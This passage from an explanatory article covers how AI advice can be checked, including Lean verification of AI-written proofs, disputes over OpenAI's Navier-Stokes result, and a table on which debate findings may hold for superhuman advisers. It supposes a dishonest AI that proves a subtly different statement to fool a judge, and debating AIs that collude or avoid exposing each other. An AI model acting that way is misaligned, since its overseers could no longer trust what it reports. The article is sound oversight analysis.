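Debate depends on persuasion, whereas Lean rejects any faulty proof, so even a hostile system can get a proof accepted only by proving something true. The certain check in the SAT trial gave judges similar protection, but the experimenter needed the answer key to provide it, while Lean needs only the proof.

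This also works when no person understands the whole argument. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, takes up tens of thousands of pages, and no human had fully understood it. In November 2026 the start-up Axiom Math announced a formal version, Quanta Magazine reports, and said it had found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers. AI has made translating proofs into formal code much faster. Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September and could do it in 30 hours by November.

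Only some of OpenAI's October results had this protection at first. Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of them, while Quanta Magazine put the share at about a third. OpenAI had warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). It withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech and colleagues counted another 14 that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level.

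### What the computer has proved

A person still has to check that the statement the computer verified is the one they care about. This is usually far easier than checking the proof. For the zeta function result, the formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function, so Leech and colleagues see little room for trickery. But four days after the release, they wrote that nobody had yet confirmed the formal statements matched the original problems.

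People can still dispute what an AI's proof establishes after software has checked it, as happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations. These equations describe how fluids move, and OpenAI's model proved that they can "blow up", giving a fluid infinite speed at some points. Scientific American reported that certification in Lean all but guarantees that the proof is correct. But Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that it seems to qualify for a million-dollar prize only through a controversial loophole. Some readers also worried that Lean had verified a weaker claim than the one in OpenAI's written version, according to Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*.

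In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Hansen (2026) argues that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Hansen also gives a mathematical argument that no program can resolve every ambiguity in ordinary mathematical writing. If so, a judge can't leave the whole translation to a machine and assume the result means the same thing. A dishonest system could exploit this by proving a statement that looks like the one the judge asked about but is slightly different. The judge would then have to spot a discrepancy in a few lines, which is much less work than finding a flaw in 199 pages but still not trivial.

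People can also accept a theorem without understanding it. Later in October, OpenAI announced further results in mathematics, computer science and physics. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "raw research data" and says the company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", organising groups to make sense of them. The mathematical results had been checked in Lean. Pearl reports that the physics group decided to hold back the AI's text and write up the work itself. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but physicists still need experiments to test whether those assumptions describe nature.

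### Advice that no program can check

Most of the advice people want can't be checked the way Lean checks a proof. No program can confirm a diagnosis, a witness's account or a forecast of next year's sales, because these depend on facts about the world. A program also can't confirm that an adviser has good intentions. Some advice, such as whether a treatment is worth its side effects, also depends on values, and a proof can't settle what the patient should care about.

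Computer programs can be checked only in part. Software can prove that a program meets a written specification, but whoever writes the specification might leave out the property that matters. Ordinary tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, which is how faulty code got past Wen and colleagues' evaluators. Chess engines judge moves extremely well but don't offer a complete proof. One reader thought giving engines to every adviser in the chess games would favour the honest one, since engines are built to find good moves and a liar would have to adapt them.

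The chess games were meant to represent advice on how to make a more powerful AI safe, which is especially hard to check. Lean could check a theorem about such a system, but nobody has a formal definition of "safe" that covers everything people would want from it. Even if an adviser proved that a design satisfies some definition, people would still have to judge whether that definition is right.

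### Which findings are likely to hold?

The table rates the main findings by how likely they are to hold for a superhuman adviser. The ratings are judgements, since no experiment has tested them directly.

| Finding | Likely to transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People often follow false advice, even after a mild warning | Likely | It happened with human and AI advisers, and greater ability should not make a liar less convincing |
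| People are poor at identifying liars from how they talk or write | Likely | Judges were close to guessing with both people and a chatbot, and a capable liar could remove the remaining clues |
| Reasons help mainly when the judge can check them | Likely | More of a superhuman adviser's reasons would be beyond the judge |
| A reliable check protects the judge from a liar | Likely, where a checker exists | The protection does not depend on the adviser's motives or ability |
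| Debate works better than a single adviser who lies half the time | Uncertain | Both sides would be stronger, but they might share errors or avoid exposing each other |
| Judges trust an adviser less after seeing its errors | Uncertain | They need clear, prompt feedback and must be able to survive the first serious error |
| A weak player can win with one honest adviser and two liars | Uncertain | This happened in one game with a small skill gap and a liar who waited too long |
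| Judges are right in 84% to 88% of debates about a hidden story | Unlikely | The figures depend on a trusted text, two prepared answers and questions people can understand |
| Advice is usually right when all the advisers agree | Unlikely | The rule needs at least one honest, well-informed adviser, or errors that are independent |
| Small fines keep advisers honest, and many pass up profitable lies | Unlikely | Both results may depend on human guilt, and an AI may not care about the fine |
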